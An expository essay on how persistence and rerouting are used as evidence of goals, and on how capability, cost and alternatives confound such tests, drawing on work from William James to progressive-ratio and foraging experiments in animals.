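# Persistence as a test of goals: how capability and cost confound it

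## What is a persistence test, and how can it miss a goal?

In a persistence test, the tester puts an obstacle between an agent and some outcome, such as a barrier between an animal and its food, to find out whether the outcome is one of the agent's goals. An agent that keeps trying or finds another way to reach the outcome probably has that goal, while one that gives up probably doesn't, or doesn't care much about it. Psychologists have reasoned this way about animals for more than a century, and researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use similar reasoning to work out what a system is trying to bring about.

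An agent can pass a persistence test in two ways. It can show *persistence*, which is how long or how hard it keeps pursuing an outcome when obstacles, failures or costs arise. It can also show *rerouting*, which means reaching the same outcome by a different path after the first is blocked. A fly that beats against a window pane for an hour persists without rerouting, while a driver who turns off at the first sign of a traffic jam reroutes with hardly any persistence.

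Failing the test is weaker evidence against a strong goal than it seems. An agent may stop because getting around the obstacle would mean giving up more than the goal is worth to it, or it may want the goal badly but be unable to find a way around. In either case, the test gives a *false negative*: a strong goal appears weak or absent.

### Where the test comes from

The American psychologist William James set out the basic idea in 1890, in the opening chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*. As Cziko retells it in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both move straight towards what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stick to the card, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach Juliet. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under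 an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds its way round the rim. Romeo will change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and can reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it. James thought that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them showed the presence of a mind.

The filings are more persistent than Romeo, since they will press against the card for as long as it is left there. James's criterion therefore has to rest on varying the means rather than on how long the behavior lasts.

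In *Psychology*, the British psychologist William McDougall (1912) extended the criterion to every living thing. He defined psychology as the science of behaviour and made striving towards an end the mark of behaviour. If you take a guinea-pig from its hole and put it on the grass, it runs back. If you push it another way, it turns round again, and if you put something in its path, it tries to get over or around it. McDougall found the same pattern in an emigrant who saves for years to go home, a salmon that climbs a river without feeding, and an amoeba that has lost its hold on a surface and throws out feelers until one touches something solid. In the simpler animals, the sign he used was persistent striving with a change of means when the first movements fail.

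McDougall's description includes an exception that matters a good deal for the test. The guinea-pig persists until it reaches its goal "or until its energy is exhausted", and a caged migratory bird beats against the bars until she escapes or is exhausted. So even in this 1912 account, an animal with a strong desire could quit, and when it quit depended on its physical limits as well as its desire. McDougall mentioned this in passing and didn't develop it.

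McDougall also made a metaphysical claim about goal-seeking, that nobody could break it down into mechanical sequences of cause and effect. He made it in a later chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, on what he called "hormic" psychology, which takes striving as basic. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley, wanted to keep McDougall's observation and drop the metaphysics. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman proposed an account of purpose based on how it works, without reference to how it feels. In this account, a condition such as hunger sets up a lasting internal state that prepares the animal for a range of related acts. The acts follow one another in seemingly random order until one of them removes the condition.

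Tolman's example came from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had shut a hungry kitten in a box with food outside. The kitten clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach for eight or ten minutes, until some movement happened to work the latch and it went out and ate. Tolman thought this behaviour already showed purpose, whether or not the kitten learned anything from it. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, one of Tolman's teachers at Harvard, emphasized that the cat learns over repeated trials to pick out the act that works. In the autobiography that makes up most of *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), Tolman credits Perry with the formula that behaviour is "both persistent and docile" (that is, teachable), and adds that he meant purpose in a non-metaphysical sense. His book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* brought these ideas together in 1932.

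On the 1920 account, the activity properly ends only in success, which excludes an animal that gives up early. More recently, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require that goal-directed behaviour start in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances along the way and come to a meaningful end, which they allow may be giving up.

Tolman's laboratory also produced some of the best early evidence of rerouting. His student D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to a box of food. He then added a raised floor so that the rats had to wade, which requires different movements and produces different sensations. If the rats had learned a chain of swimming strokes, they should have had to relearn the maze. Cziko reports that they needed only one run to adjust and then did as well as before. Carroll's *Purpose and Cognition* describes how Tolman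 eventually concluded that animals in mazes learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings instead of a set of separate responses.

Philosophers took up the criterion in the 1940s, when engineers were building machines that seemed to meet it. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course when its target turns, much as a falcon does. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a property that both might share, which he called *plasticity*. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023) traces the concept to a work of 1947. In the version given in *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. Writers in this tradition, including Ernest Nagel, paired plasticity with persistence, which in their technical sense means that the system makes changes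 to stay on course when disturbances "within a certain range" would otherwise prevent the outcome. The definitions were attractive because neither mentions minds or desires. Observers could in principle check for both properties by running trials.

The definition requires a falcon to compensate only for a range of disturbances, because no falcon can compensate for all of them, and a stricter definition would mean that nothing has a goal. But that range depends on how well the falcon flies and how much energy it will spend, as well as on how much it wants the prey.

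### Goals that no path reaches

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a deeper objection, which Tugby presents from a book of 1963. The objection is that a system can have a goal that no available path reaches. Suppose a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Nothing it can do there will catch a mouse. If having a goal means reaching it by several paths, the cat doesn't have the goal of catching a mouse, which is absurd. The same problem arises with a badly tuned machine that overshoots its target every time, and with a process that some outside event cuts short. Kodaj gives the case of a foetus that dies in an accident. If its development was directed at an end before the accident, it never reached that end.

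Scheffler argued that if Braithwaite dropped the requirement of success and counted paths that merely head towards the goal, he could no longer say which goal it was. A crouching cat, for example, might be waiting for a mouse or a bird. The same problem arose in a real experiment, with Thorndike's kitten. In 1920 Tolman took the kitten to be struggling for food, since eating removed its hunger, but in his autobiography he describes the cat as persistent about getting out of the box. Thorndike had noticed that the kitten paid little attention to the food and seemed to be fighting its confinement. Its eight minutes of clawing are good evidence that it wanted something, but rather poor evidence of whether it wanted food or escape.

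The natural repair is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, but it might not have chased a bird that landed nearby. Tugby credits this move to commentators such as Andrew Woodfield, and experimenters do the same when they change a situation and watch what happens. This handles the empty hole well enough, but a cat with a broken leg would stay where it is when a mouse comes out, though it may want the mouse as much as ever. One could amend the condition to say that the cat would chase the mouse if it were able to and if the chase were worth the trouble. The injured cat then counts as having the goal, but "worth the trouble" already depends on how much the cat values the mouse, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Tugby reaches a similar conclusion about such analyses in general, arguing that the obvious versions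 either run into counterexamples or become empty.

A practical tester needs some account of how value, ability and cost together determine when an agent quits, but can work without a definition of a goal.

### A model of quitting

Suppose an agent can get something it wants by doing *n* units of work. The units might be lever presses, metres of detour or minutes of search. Three quantities describe the agent:

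- *V* is the value of the goal to the agent.
- *p* is the success probability: the chance, as the agent judges it, that the effort will reach the goal.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the cost to the agent of each unit of work, on the same scale as *V*.

The agent expects to gain *pV* and to pay κ*n*, and it pays whether or not it succeeds. So it accepts the work if

*pV* > κ*n*

and its *quitting point*, the amount of work beyond which it refuses, is

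*n\** = *pV* / κ

This simple model assumes that the agent learns the cost in advance and decides once, that each unit costs the same, and, most importantly, that *p* does not depend on *n*. In many real tasks, *p* does depend on *n*. Someone looking for lost keys is more likely to find them the more rooms they search, and an animal that has failed twenty times may well rate its chances lower than it did at the start. The simple model is enough to show the problem, and these complications make the problem worse.

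Here are four agents.

| Agent | *V* | *p* | κ | Quitting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| D | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

A, B and D value the goal equally, and two and a half times as much as C does. A tester who ranks the four by persistence puts A first, C second, and B and D tied for last, even though C values the goal least.

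A pass-or-fail test is no better. If the tester sets up a barrier that takes 3.3 units of work to get around, A and C go around it, B and D do not, and the tester reports that B and D lack the goal. With a barrier of 2 units, all four agents would have tried, and with a barrier of 5, only A would have. The result depends on the barrier height the tester chooses, even though the agents' goals stay the same.

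B's false negative comes from lack of ability. *Capability* is what an agent can do when it fully uses its abilities, and we may suppose that B has little of it for this task and knows it. B declines because the attempt would probably fail. An agent that underrated its ability would stop at the same point. Lack of ability can also cause a false negative after the agent has agreed to try. If *p* is accurate, B will accept the 2-unit barrier and still fail to reach the goal seven times in ten, compared with once in ten for A. A tester who looks only at whether the agent reached the goal will score B as indifferent on most trials, even though B tried every time.

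D has all of A's ability but higher *cost sensitivity*, meaning that each added unit of effort, time or risk weighs more heavily against continuing. A tired or injured animal might be like D, and so might a healthy one foraging near predators, since each extra minute in the open carries more risk. If D did the 9 units that A does, it would reach the goal just as often. D refuses because the added effort, time or risk weighs too heavily against continuing, but from the outside its refusal looks exactly like B's.

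Measuring the quitting point more precisely would not tell these cases apart, because one quitting point gives one equation with three unknowns. A quitting point of exactly 3 fits both B and D. It also fits an agent with A's ability and costs that values the goal at only 3.33, one that values it at 100 but thinks it has a 3 per cent chance, and infinitely many other combinations. Measuring *n\** to ten decimal places would fix the ratio *pV*/κ very precisely but leave *V* undetermined.

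A tester who also had independent figures for κ and *p* could recover the value by rearranging the formula as *V* = κ*n\**/*p*: 1 × 3 / 0.3 = 10 for B, 3 × 3 / 0.9 = 10 for D, and 1 × 3.6 / 0.9 = 4 for C. Independent figures are hard to get, because behaviour always depends on belief and desire together and the tester has mostly behaviour to go on. It is easier to compare one agent with itself. If B will do 3 units for one reward and 6 for another, and its chances and its cost per unit are the same in both cases, then it values the second reward twice as much. That comparison doesn't show whether B wants either reward more than D does.

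The formula omits another influence on quitting, the *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best alternative an agent gives up by continuing. Thorndike's kitten had almost none, since it could do little else in the box. Scheffler's cat might have a whole barn to hunt in. If there is a hole ten metres away where mice are more active, the cat gives up a chance of a mouse by staying at the empty one. It will therefore leave sooner than a cat with nowhere else to go, though it wants the mouse just as much.

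## When is giving up the best way to pursue a goal?

A cat that leaves an empty mousehole early may catch more mice. Animals that feed from scattered clumps of food have to decide many times a day when to move on, and behavioural ecologists have worked out when they should. Most of that work starts from the *marginal value theorem*, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976.

### The marginal value theorem

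Suppose food comes in patches, such as berry bushes, with nothing to eat in between. An animal picks quickly at first and then more slowly as the bush empties. Let *g*(*t*) be the amount of food it has gathered after *t* minutes in a patch, and let *T* be the travel time to the next patch. If the patches are all alike and the animal stays *t* minutes in each, it gathers *g*(*t*) every *t* + *T* minutes. Its long-run rate of gain is

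*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

The best stay is the one that makes *R* as large as possible. Setting the derivative of *R* to zero gives

*g*′(*t\**) = *g*(*t\**) / (*t\** + *T*)

The left side is the animal's rate of food gain at the moment it leaves, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. So the animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average for the habitat. Until then, another minute on the bush brings in more food than an average minute, and afterwards it brings in less. The rule also holds when some patches start with more food than others, so the animal should leave every patch at the same rate of gain.

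For a worked example, take *g*(*t*) = 10(1 − e^(−*t*/5)). Each patch holds 10 units of food, and the animal gathers 2 units a minute at first and steadily less after that. The condition for the best stay becomes

5e^(*t*/5) = *t* + *T* + 5

which is easy to solve numerically.

| Travel time (minutes) | Best stay (minutes) | Food gathered per patch | Food left behind | Average gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
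| 5 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

An animal that makes short journeys between patches of food should leave nearly a third of the food in each patch. An animal that wants food just as much but makes long journeys should stay in each patch about 70 per cent longer, because the next one is far away.

If all food becomes worth twice as much to the animal, perhaps because it has young to feed, the condition becomes 2*g*′(*t*) = 2*g*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). The 2s cancel, so the best stays are still 5.7 and 9.7 minutes. A factor of a hundred would cancel too. The remaining berries on this bush are worth more than before, but so are the berries on every other bush, so the animal has no new reason to stay or leave. In this setting, we can't infer anything from the animal's persistence about how much food matters to it.

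That is consistent with the simple model of quitting, in which the quitting point rises in proportion to the value of the goal, because that model assumes the cost of each unit of work stays the same when the goal becomes more valuable. In Charnov's model, the only cost of staying is time the animal could spend gathering food elsewhere, so that cost rises when food becomes more valuable.

The cancellation holds only when every minute costs the animal the same, whether it is feeding or travelling. Suppose a hawk hunts near the bushes, so that each minute in a patch costs the animal 0.5 units more than a minute of travel. With a travel time of 5 minutes, the best stay drops from 5.7 minutes to about 4.1. The value of food now affects persistence, though rather weakly. Doubling it lengthens the best stay to about 4.9 minutes, and further increases bring the stay closer to 5.7 minutes but never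 past it.

Richer food has a much larger effect on how long an animal should stay if only one patch improves. Suppose the animal finds one bush with berries worth twice the usual amount in an otherwise unchanged habitat. It should stay until its rate of gain there falls to the ordinary average of 0.64, which takes about 9.2 minutes instead of 5.7. How long an animal stays can therefore show what a patch is worth to it compared with the alternatives.

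### Do animals leave on time?

R. J. Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 with great tits. He deprived the birds of food and then let them forage in two environments that differed only in the distance between patches. As the theorem predicts, they stayed longer in each patch when the next one was farther away. J. R. Krebs and colleagues had published an experiment in 1974 on the effect of a habitat's average capture rate. Their birds hunted for prey in groups of pine cones, and the experimenters recorded how long a bird kept searching after its last catch before giving up on a patch. Within one environment this time was the same for every type of patch, and it was shorter in environments where the birds caught more on average.

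The theorem applies to anything with diminishing returns. A male yellow dung fly fertilizes more eggs the longer he mates with one female, but each extra minute adds fewer, and it delays his search for another female. Parker and Stuart calculated in 1976 that he should stop after about 40 minutes, and the average they observed was 36 minutes.

Other animals stay in a patch too long. Cassini, Kacelnik and Segura (1990) found that screaming hairy armadillos and guinea pigs changed their stays in the direction the theorem predicts, but used up each patch more than it predicts. The animals may need extra time to find out how good a patch is when the environment is unpredictable, or they may be doing more than feeding, such as avoiding predators or looking for mates. Neither explanation involves wanting the food more, so a tester can't treat the extra time as a sign of stronger desire.

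The clearest demonstration of how alternatives affect persistence comes from rats. On an ordinary progressive-ratio schedule, where each successive reward requires more responses than the last, a rat can only keep pressing or stop earning. Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025), in *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, gave 24 rats a third option. The first sugar pellet required one press of a lever, the second required two, and so on. A second lever reset the requirement to one press, but only after a delay of 10 or 60 seconds, depending on the session, during which both levers retracted. In a third kind of session, the second lever did nothing. The rising requirement corresponds to a food patch running out, and the delay corresponds to travel to a new patch.

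If a rat makes *p* presses per second, the reset delay is *D* seconds, and collecting and eating a pellet takes 2 seconds, then a run of *n* pellets takes

*D* + 2*n* + *n*(*n* + 1)/(2*p*)

seconds in all. The number of pellets per second is highest when *n* is close to √(2*pD*). The value of a pellet doesn't appear in this expression, but the rat's speed does. A rat that can press four times as fast as another should work for twice as many pellets before resetting, even if it likes them no better. So capability can change the best quitting point even when success is certain.

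Rivera and colleagues report that, at one press per second, the best run is 6 pellets for the short delay and 15 for the long one. At that rate, their formula gives 4 or 5 pellets for the short delay and 11 for the long one; it gives 6 and 15 at two presses per second. If the same error affected their calculations for individual rats, the true optima are lower than the ones they report.

These averages exclude one rat that hardly ever touched the reset lever. The others earned an average of 328 pellets per 45-minute session with the short delay, 210 with the long delay and 67 with no reset. In the sessions with no reset, they made over 800 more presses than in either of the others, for a fifth to a third of the food. Each pellet required one more press than the last, so a typical rat that could not reset made more than 60 presses for its final pellet. When it could reset, its runs were shorter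 by about 60 pellets with the short delay and about 55 with the long one. The pellets were the same in all the sessions, and the rats got far more of them by quitting early, but a tester who compared these quitting points without knowing about the reset lever would conclude that the pellets had lost most of their appeal.

Across 87 sessions with a working reset lever, the length of the rats' runs rose and fell with the calculated optimum (a correlation of 0.81), but the typical run was longer than the optimum in 85 of those sessions. Males exceeded the optimum by an average of 5.7 pellets and females by 2.9, and in both sexes the faster pressers exceeded it by more. Researchers have found many species persisting too long in similar ways and haven't agreed on the cause.

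Rats that worked longest in one kind of session also tended to work longest in the others, and Rivera and colleagues take this as a sign that all three measure a stable sensitivity to cost. Speed could explain part of this consistency, because a fast rat should work longer in either kind of reset session. Speed doesn't measure only ability, though. A hungrier rat may press faster, in which case the value of food does affect its persistence, through *p*. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't vary the value of the pellets.

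### Does past effort keep an animal going?

In Charnov's model, the time an animal has already spent in a patch matters only because the animal has eaten some of the food there. But people often finish a bad film because they have already watched an hour of it, or put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent. Economists call this the *sunk cost fallacy*. If animals do the same, they persist partly because of the effort they have already made, and a tester who finds an animal still working after a long time will overestimate how much it values the goal.

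In 2018 the neuroscientist Brian Sweis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported the effect in mice, rats and humans. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they used 32 mice and later 10 rats, and made them fast for several hours beforehand. Each animal ran around a loop called Restaurant Row, which had four feeding sites, each with a different flavour of food. When the animal reached a site, a tone signalled how long it would have to wait for the food, a random time between 1 and 30 seconds. It could skip the offer or enter a waiting zone, where the countdown began, and it could still quit before the food arrived. The session had a time limit, so waiting at one site left less time for the others. The human volunteers did a similar task on a computer, waiting for download bars to fill so that they could watch short videos.

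The crucial comparison is between subjects that have the same time left to wait but have already waited for different lengths of time. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two offers for the same reward. An animal that accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, and so does an animal that accepts a 25-second offer and waits 15 seconds. With the same time left, both animals and humans were more likely to finish the wait when they had already waited longer.

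Ott, Masset and colleagues argued in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022) that this pattern would appear even if no animal cared about the time it had spent. Their example is an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. She wants coffee more on some mornings than on others, and tends to leave the queue early when she wants it less. Her long waits are therefore mostly from mornings when she wanted it more and was always likely to stay to the end. Statisticians call this *attrition bias*, which also occurs in clinical trials when the patients who drop out differ from those who remain.

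Suppose 100 trials begin with a keen animal and 100 with a lukewarm one. Every five seconds, 10 per cent of the remaining keen animals and 50 per cent of the remaining lukewarm ones quit. After 5 seconds, 90 keen and 50 lukewarm trials are left, and 61 per cent of these will last another 10 seconds. After 15 seconds, about 73 keen and 12 or 13 lukewarm trials are left, and 73 per cent of these will last another 10 seconds. Commitment seems to grow with the time invested because the lukewarm animals quit sooner, even though no animal becomes more committed.

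Ott and colleagues' model is closer to the real task. A simulated animal starts each trial with a certain willingness to wait, measured in seconds, and accepts the offer if its willingness exceeds the delay. Its willingness then drifts up or down at random, and the animal quits if this falls below the time remaining. In a preprint of the same title, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) gave the settings: an average willingness of 18 seconds, a standard deviation of 5 seconds between trials, and a random step each second with a standard deviation of 3. Over a million simulated trials, the model reproduced the pattern Sweis and colleagues had found. It filters the trials twice, because an animal accepts a long offer only if its willingness starts high, and then quits if its willingness drifts too low.

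Redish, Sweis and colleagues rejected the model. Their first reply, *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans* (2021), found it incompatible with data from several variants of the tasks. In a longer reply, Redish and colleagues (2022) weakened the model's initial filtering by making the simulated animal accept every offer, and the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong as before. Across 36 combinations of settings, they found no linear relation between the size of the effect and the amount of attrition. They traced the effect instead to a threshold for quitting that falls by one second every second, and to willingness that can drift upwards without limit. They argued that both features make the simulated animal sensitive to the time it has spent.

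This objection is weaker than it seems. Redish and colleagues measured attrition only in the willingness that animals had at the start of a trial, but Ott and colleagues had argued that quitting also filters later changes in willingness. The falling threshold equals the time remaining, so with 10 seconds left it is 10 whether the animal has waited 5 seconds or 15. Two simulated animals with the same willingness at that moment have the same chance of finishing, so any difference between the groups must come from how willing their remaining members are. The two sides also mean somewhat different things by "sensitivity to sunk costs". Redish's group counts any growth in commitment with time spent, whereas Ott's group requires the time spent to help cause that growth. A tester who wants to infer value from persistence needs to know whether time spent is a cause.

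The other part of the reply by Redish's group, which compares the model with real animals, is stronger. Using data from 208 mice and 46 rats, they measured how sharply each animal separated the offers it accepted from those it skipped, and from this estimated how much its willingness to wait varied. The model could match the size of the sunk-cost effect only by mispredicting how an animal's chance of finishing a wait it had just begun depended on the wait's length. That is good evidence against this particular model. But Ott and colleagues offered it as a simple illustration and didn't claim that it explained all the behaviour, and a model with a different kind of variation might fit better.

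Two further findings fit either explanation. First, Redish and colleagues showed that the effect appears mainly in bad deals, where the remaining wait is longer than the animal would normally accept. They suggest that the animal is struggling to admit a mistake, but when they ran Ott's model, it produced the same pattern. Second, in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, Kazinka and colleagues (2021) tested people online and found that the effect disappeared when participants had to watch for a change in a button while they waited. Redish's group concludes that people must attend to the countdown for sunk costs to build up. Ott's group points out that the distracted participants hardly ever quit, even on poor offers, so there was little attrition to produce the effect.

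Ott and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether time already spent waiting causes an animal to stay or only correlates with staying. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter replaces the countdown with a new one of random length. The time already spent then has no connection with the original offer, so if it still predicts whether the animal stays, it is probably a cause. In their simulations of this procedure, an agent with a built-in sunk-cost bias showed the effect and an ordinary agent did not. The experiment works only if the animal judges the new offer without leftover enthusiasm from the old one.

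Until someone rules out attrition, the same doubt applies to other studies that compare subjects by effort spent and effort remaining. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, monkeys followed a moving target with a joystick and were more likely to finish a trial the longer they had been following it. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* uses a similar analysis for mice that kept returning to a lever after the effort it required had become unreasonable.

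Even a real sunk-cost effect might not be a mistake. Redish and colleagues give the example of a runner near the end of a marathon who is so exhausted that the last few miles don't seem worth running. The miles already run are some evidence that finishing was worth a lot when the race began, and acting on that evidence can correct for giving too much weight to the present pain.

Whichever side is right, Restaurant Row reveals something about value. Each subject has a limit on the wait it will usually accept for each flavour or type of video. In rats and mice these limits stay much the same from day to day, and in humans they agree with people's stated preferences. An animal that wants to get the most from a session should accept a wait whenever the reward is worth more than it could earn elsewhere in the same time. Its limit for a flavour is therefore the value of that flavour divided by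 the average value the animal earns per second. A rat that will wait 20 seconds for banana pellets and 10 for plain ones probably values banana about twice as much. But if every flavour became twice as valuable to the rat, its average earnings would also double, and its limits would stay the same.

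## What does the amount of work an animal will do for a reward measure?

The rats with a reset lever quit early because they had a better option. Most experiments on motivation remove that option and use an ordinary progressive-ratio schedule, with the animal alone in a small chamber where only one lever delivers a reward. The animal's *breakpoint* is the last requirement it completes before it stops.

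The method goes back to *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength* (Hodos, 1961). Hodos trained four rats to press a lever for a reward and raised the number of presses required by a fixed amount after each reward. When Hodos changed the reward's concentration, its volume, or how hungry the rats were, the number of presses in the last completed run (the breakpoint) changed too. The lever always delivers the reward once the rat has done the work, so *p* should be close to 1. In the simple model of quitting, a higher breakpoint then means a higher *V*, as long as κ doesn't change.

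The breakpoint became a standard measure because it is a single number, it takes an hour or two to collect, and the subject needs no language. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, list studies that used it in rats, mice, pigeons, monkeys and humans. They also explain that drug developers need a way to measure motivation in rodents, because apathy is common in schizophrenia, depression, Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease, and existing treatments do little for it. In their rats, tripling the reward raised the breakpoint, and an hour of free food beforehand lowered it.

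### What else moves the breakpoint

If a rat quits when the next reward takes more work than it is worth, it should stop at about the same work requirement whether that requirement rises in small steps or large ones. Hodos and Kalman tested this in 1963, again with four rats. According to their abstract, which Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces, larger steps led to a larger final run of responses, even though the rats earned far fewer rewards.

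Suppose a rat is about to start a run of 100 presses. If the requirement has risen in steps of 5, the rat has already made 950 presses and eaten 19 rewards. If it has risen in steps of 20, the rat has made 200 presses and eaten 4 rewards. The first rat is probably more tired and less hungry, so it has two reasons to stop sooner, and its breakpoint doesn't show how much each contributed. The schedule changes both κ and *V* while the tester is trying to measure them.

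Satiation can hide the effect of a better reward. With large steps, Hodos and Kalman's rats did a larger final run for a larger drink. With small steps, they filled up as they drank and their performance declined, so a tester who used only small steps would have missed the difference.

Later evidence on step size is less clear. Hailwood and colleagues put 12 rats on a linear schedule (1, 5, 9, 13 presses and so on) and 12 on an exponential one, where the steps grow (1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and so on). By the time a rat reaches a run of about 100 presses, it has eaten 24 rewards on the linear schedule but only 14 on the exponential one, so the exponential group should have gone further. The average breakpoints were almost identical. But breakpoints vary so much between rats that groups of this size could easily miss a real difference. When Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015) tested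 12 rats on the same exponential schedule in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, the average breakpoint was 163 presses and the standard deviation was about 134.

Researchers also differ on how long an animal must pause before they count it as having stopped. Hailwood and colleagues waited three minutes for another response, and Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues waited five. *Improving preclinical to clinical translation of cognitive function for aging-related disorders* used a two-minute limit for marmosets, while *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats* allowed rats an hour without earning a reward before the session ended.

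Most sessions have a time limit, and if an animal is still working when time runs out, its breakpoint is recorded as the last run it finished. This affects keen animals most. When Hailwood and colleagues gave one pellet per run, 7 of their 24 rats were still working at the 45-minute limit, and when they gave three, 14 were. For those 14 rats, the breakpoint measures how far they got in 45 minutes, which depends on how fast they work.

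The physical difficulty of a response also affects how an animal works. Skjoldager, Pierre and Mittleman (1993) raised the lever and made it stiffer, and their rats paused longer before each run of presses and pressed more slowly once they began (cited in Brackney, Cheung and colleagues, 2011, *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance*). But muscular effort is probably not the only reason animals quit. Hailwood and colleagues used a touchscreen that detects responses with infrared beams and requires no force, and many of their rats still stopped.

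Some laboratories add control tasks to rule out a lack of ability. In *Schizophrenia-associated 22q11.2 deletion elevates striatal acetylcholine and disrupts thalamostriatal projections*, mice with a genetic deletion linked to schizophrenia pressed less than their littermates on two progressive-ratio schedules with different step sizes. But they learned to press about as well as their littermates, drank as much sweetened milk when it was free, and pressed a similar amount on a schedule where the requirement did not steadily rise. So the mice could press and they liked the milk. They may still have tired sooner as the runs got longer, which these controls would not detect.

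An animal may also press more because it is doing more of everything. Bailey, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Strategy for Dissecting Goal-Directed Action and Arousal Components*, gave mice methamphetamine. On a progressive-ratio schedule, the drugged mice pressed more, worked for longer and earned more milk, which could mean that the drug made them want milk more. In a second task, mice had to hold the lever down, for 2 seconds the first time and 13 per cent longer for each further reward. Undrugged mice held it longer and earned more when they were hungry or when the reward was a sweeter sugar solution, so performance on this task does depend on the value of the reward. Methamphetamine lengthened the average session from 63 to 113 minutes and raised the number of failed presses from about 31 to 167, but the mice did not earn significantly more milk.

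Bailey and colleagues conclude that the drug increased arousal but left goal-directed motivation unchanged. The evidence for increased arousal is good, but the evidence for unchanged motivation is weaker. A restless mouse may find it hard to hold a lever down, so a drug that made mice want milk more but also made them worse at holding still could have produced the same result.

Habit is another possible cause of persistence, since an animal that has pressed a lever thousands of times might go on pressing just because it has been pressing. Ihara, Shikano and colleagues (2024), in *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, fitted several models to the choices mice made between a working lever, a dummy lever and the food tray. In the best model, the probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to

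exp(β*Q*ₐ + φₐ*C*ₐ)

Here *Q*ₐ is the value the mouse has learned to expect from the action, and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the action with the higher value. *C*ₐ is how often the mouse has chosen the action recently. If φₐ is positive, the mouse tends to repeat the action whatever its value. If φₐ is negative, the mouse tends to avoid repeating the action.

Including *C*ₐ improved the fit considerably, but φₐ was close to zero for the working lever. The largest effect was at the food tray, where φₐ was about −14, meaning that a mouse that had just checked the tray tended not to check it again straight away. The model therefore gives little reason to think that habit raises the breakpoint. It was not well suited to testing this, though, because Ihara and colleagues ran it for as many choices as the mouse had made, with no option to quit. The lower breakpoints of rats that had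 just eaten also count against a pure habit, which should not weaken when the animal is full.

Even without these confounds, the breakpoint records only the size of the last run of presses an animal completes, and leaves out everything else it did in the session. Ihara and colleagues' mice pressed the working lever an average of 885 times in a session and checked the tray 183 times. Mice given a low dose of methamphetamine checked the tray more often, but their breakpoints didn't change. The measure is also coarse. Late in a session on the exponential schedule, the requirement rises from 118 presses to 145 and then to 178, so finishing one more run raises an animal's score by more than a fifth.

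### Fitting the whole session

In 2012 C. M. Bradshaw and Peter Killeen published a model that uses the response rates from the whole session. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of presses in run *i*, and let *T*ᵢ be the time from the end of the previous reward to the last press of the run. As Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues present it, the model begins with the pause before the first press, which grows with the time the previous run took:

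*P*ᵢ = *T*₀ + *kT*ᵢ₋₁

Once the rat starts pressing, its rate is

*R*ᵢ = 1 / [δ(1 + *T*ᵢ₋₁/*a*)]

and the whole run takes *T*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ + *N*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ seconds.

The parameter δ is the shortest time in which the rat can make a press, so it stands for physical ability. The parameter *a* is the number of seconds for which one reward keeps the rat active, and Bradshaw and Killeen treat it as an index of the reward's incentive value. The rat presses at its maximum rate of 1/δ if the previous run took almost no time, and at half that rate if it took *a* seconds. One session can yield estimates of both parameters because the early runs are short and mostly determine δ, while the decline in later runs determines *a* relative to δ.

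Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues tested the model on two groups of 12 rats, one working for sugar solution and the other for corn oil. They first kept the rats at 80 per cent of their normal weight and later let them eat freely. Hunger raised *a* for both foods and had no detectable effect on δ, as expected if *a* measures incentive and δ measures ability. Earlier work had found that *a* rises with the volume of a sugar reward and that some sedative drugs increase δ. Hunger also affected the pauses, but Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this effect.

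Comparing the two foods shows how much information a breakpoint can leave out. These are the averages for hungry rats after an injection with no active drug.

| | Sugar solution | Corn oil |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pause, *T*₀ (seconds) | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Growth of the pause, *k* | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Minimum time per press, δ (seconds) | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Incentive value, *a* (seconds) | 23 | 70 |
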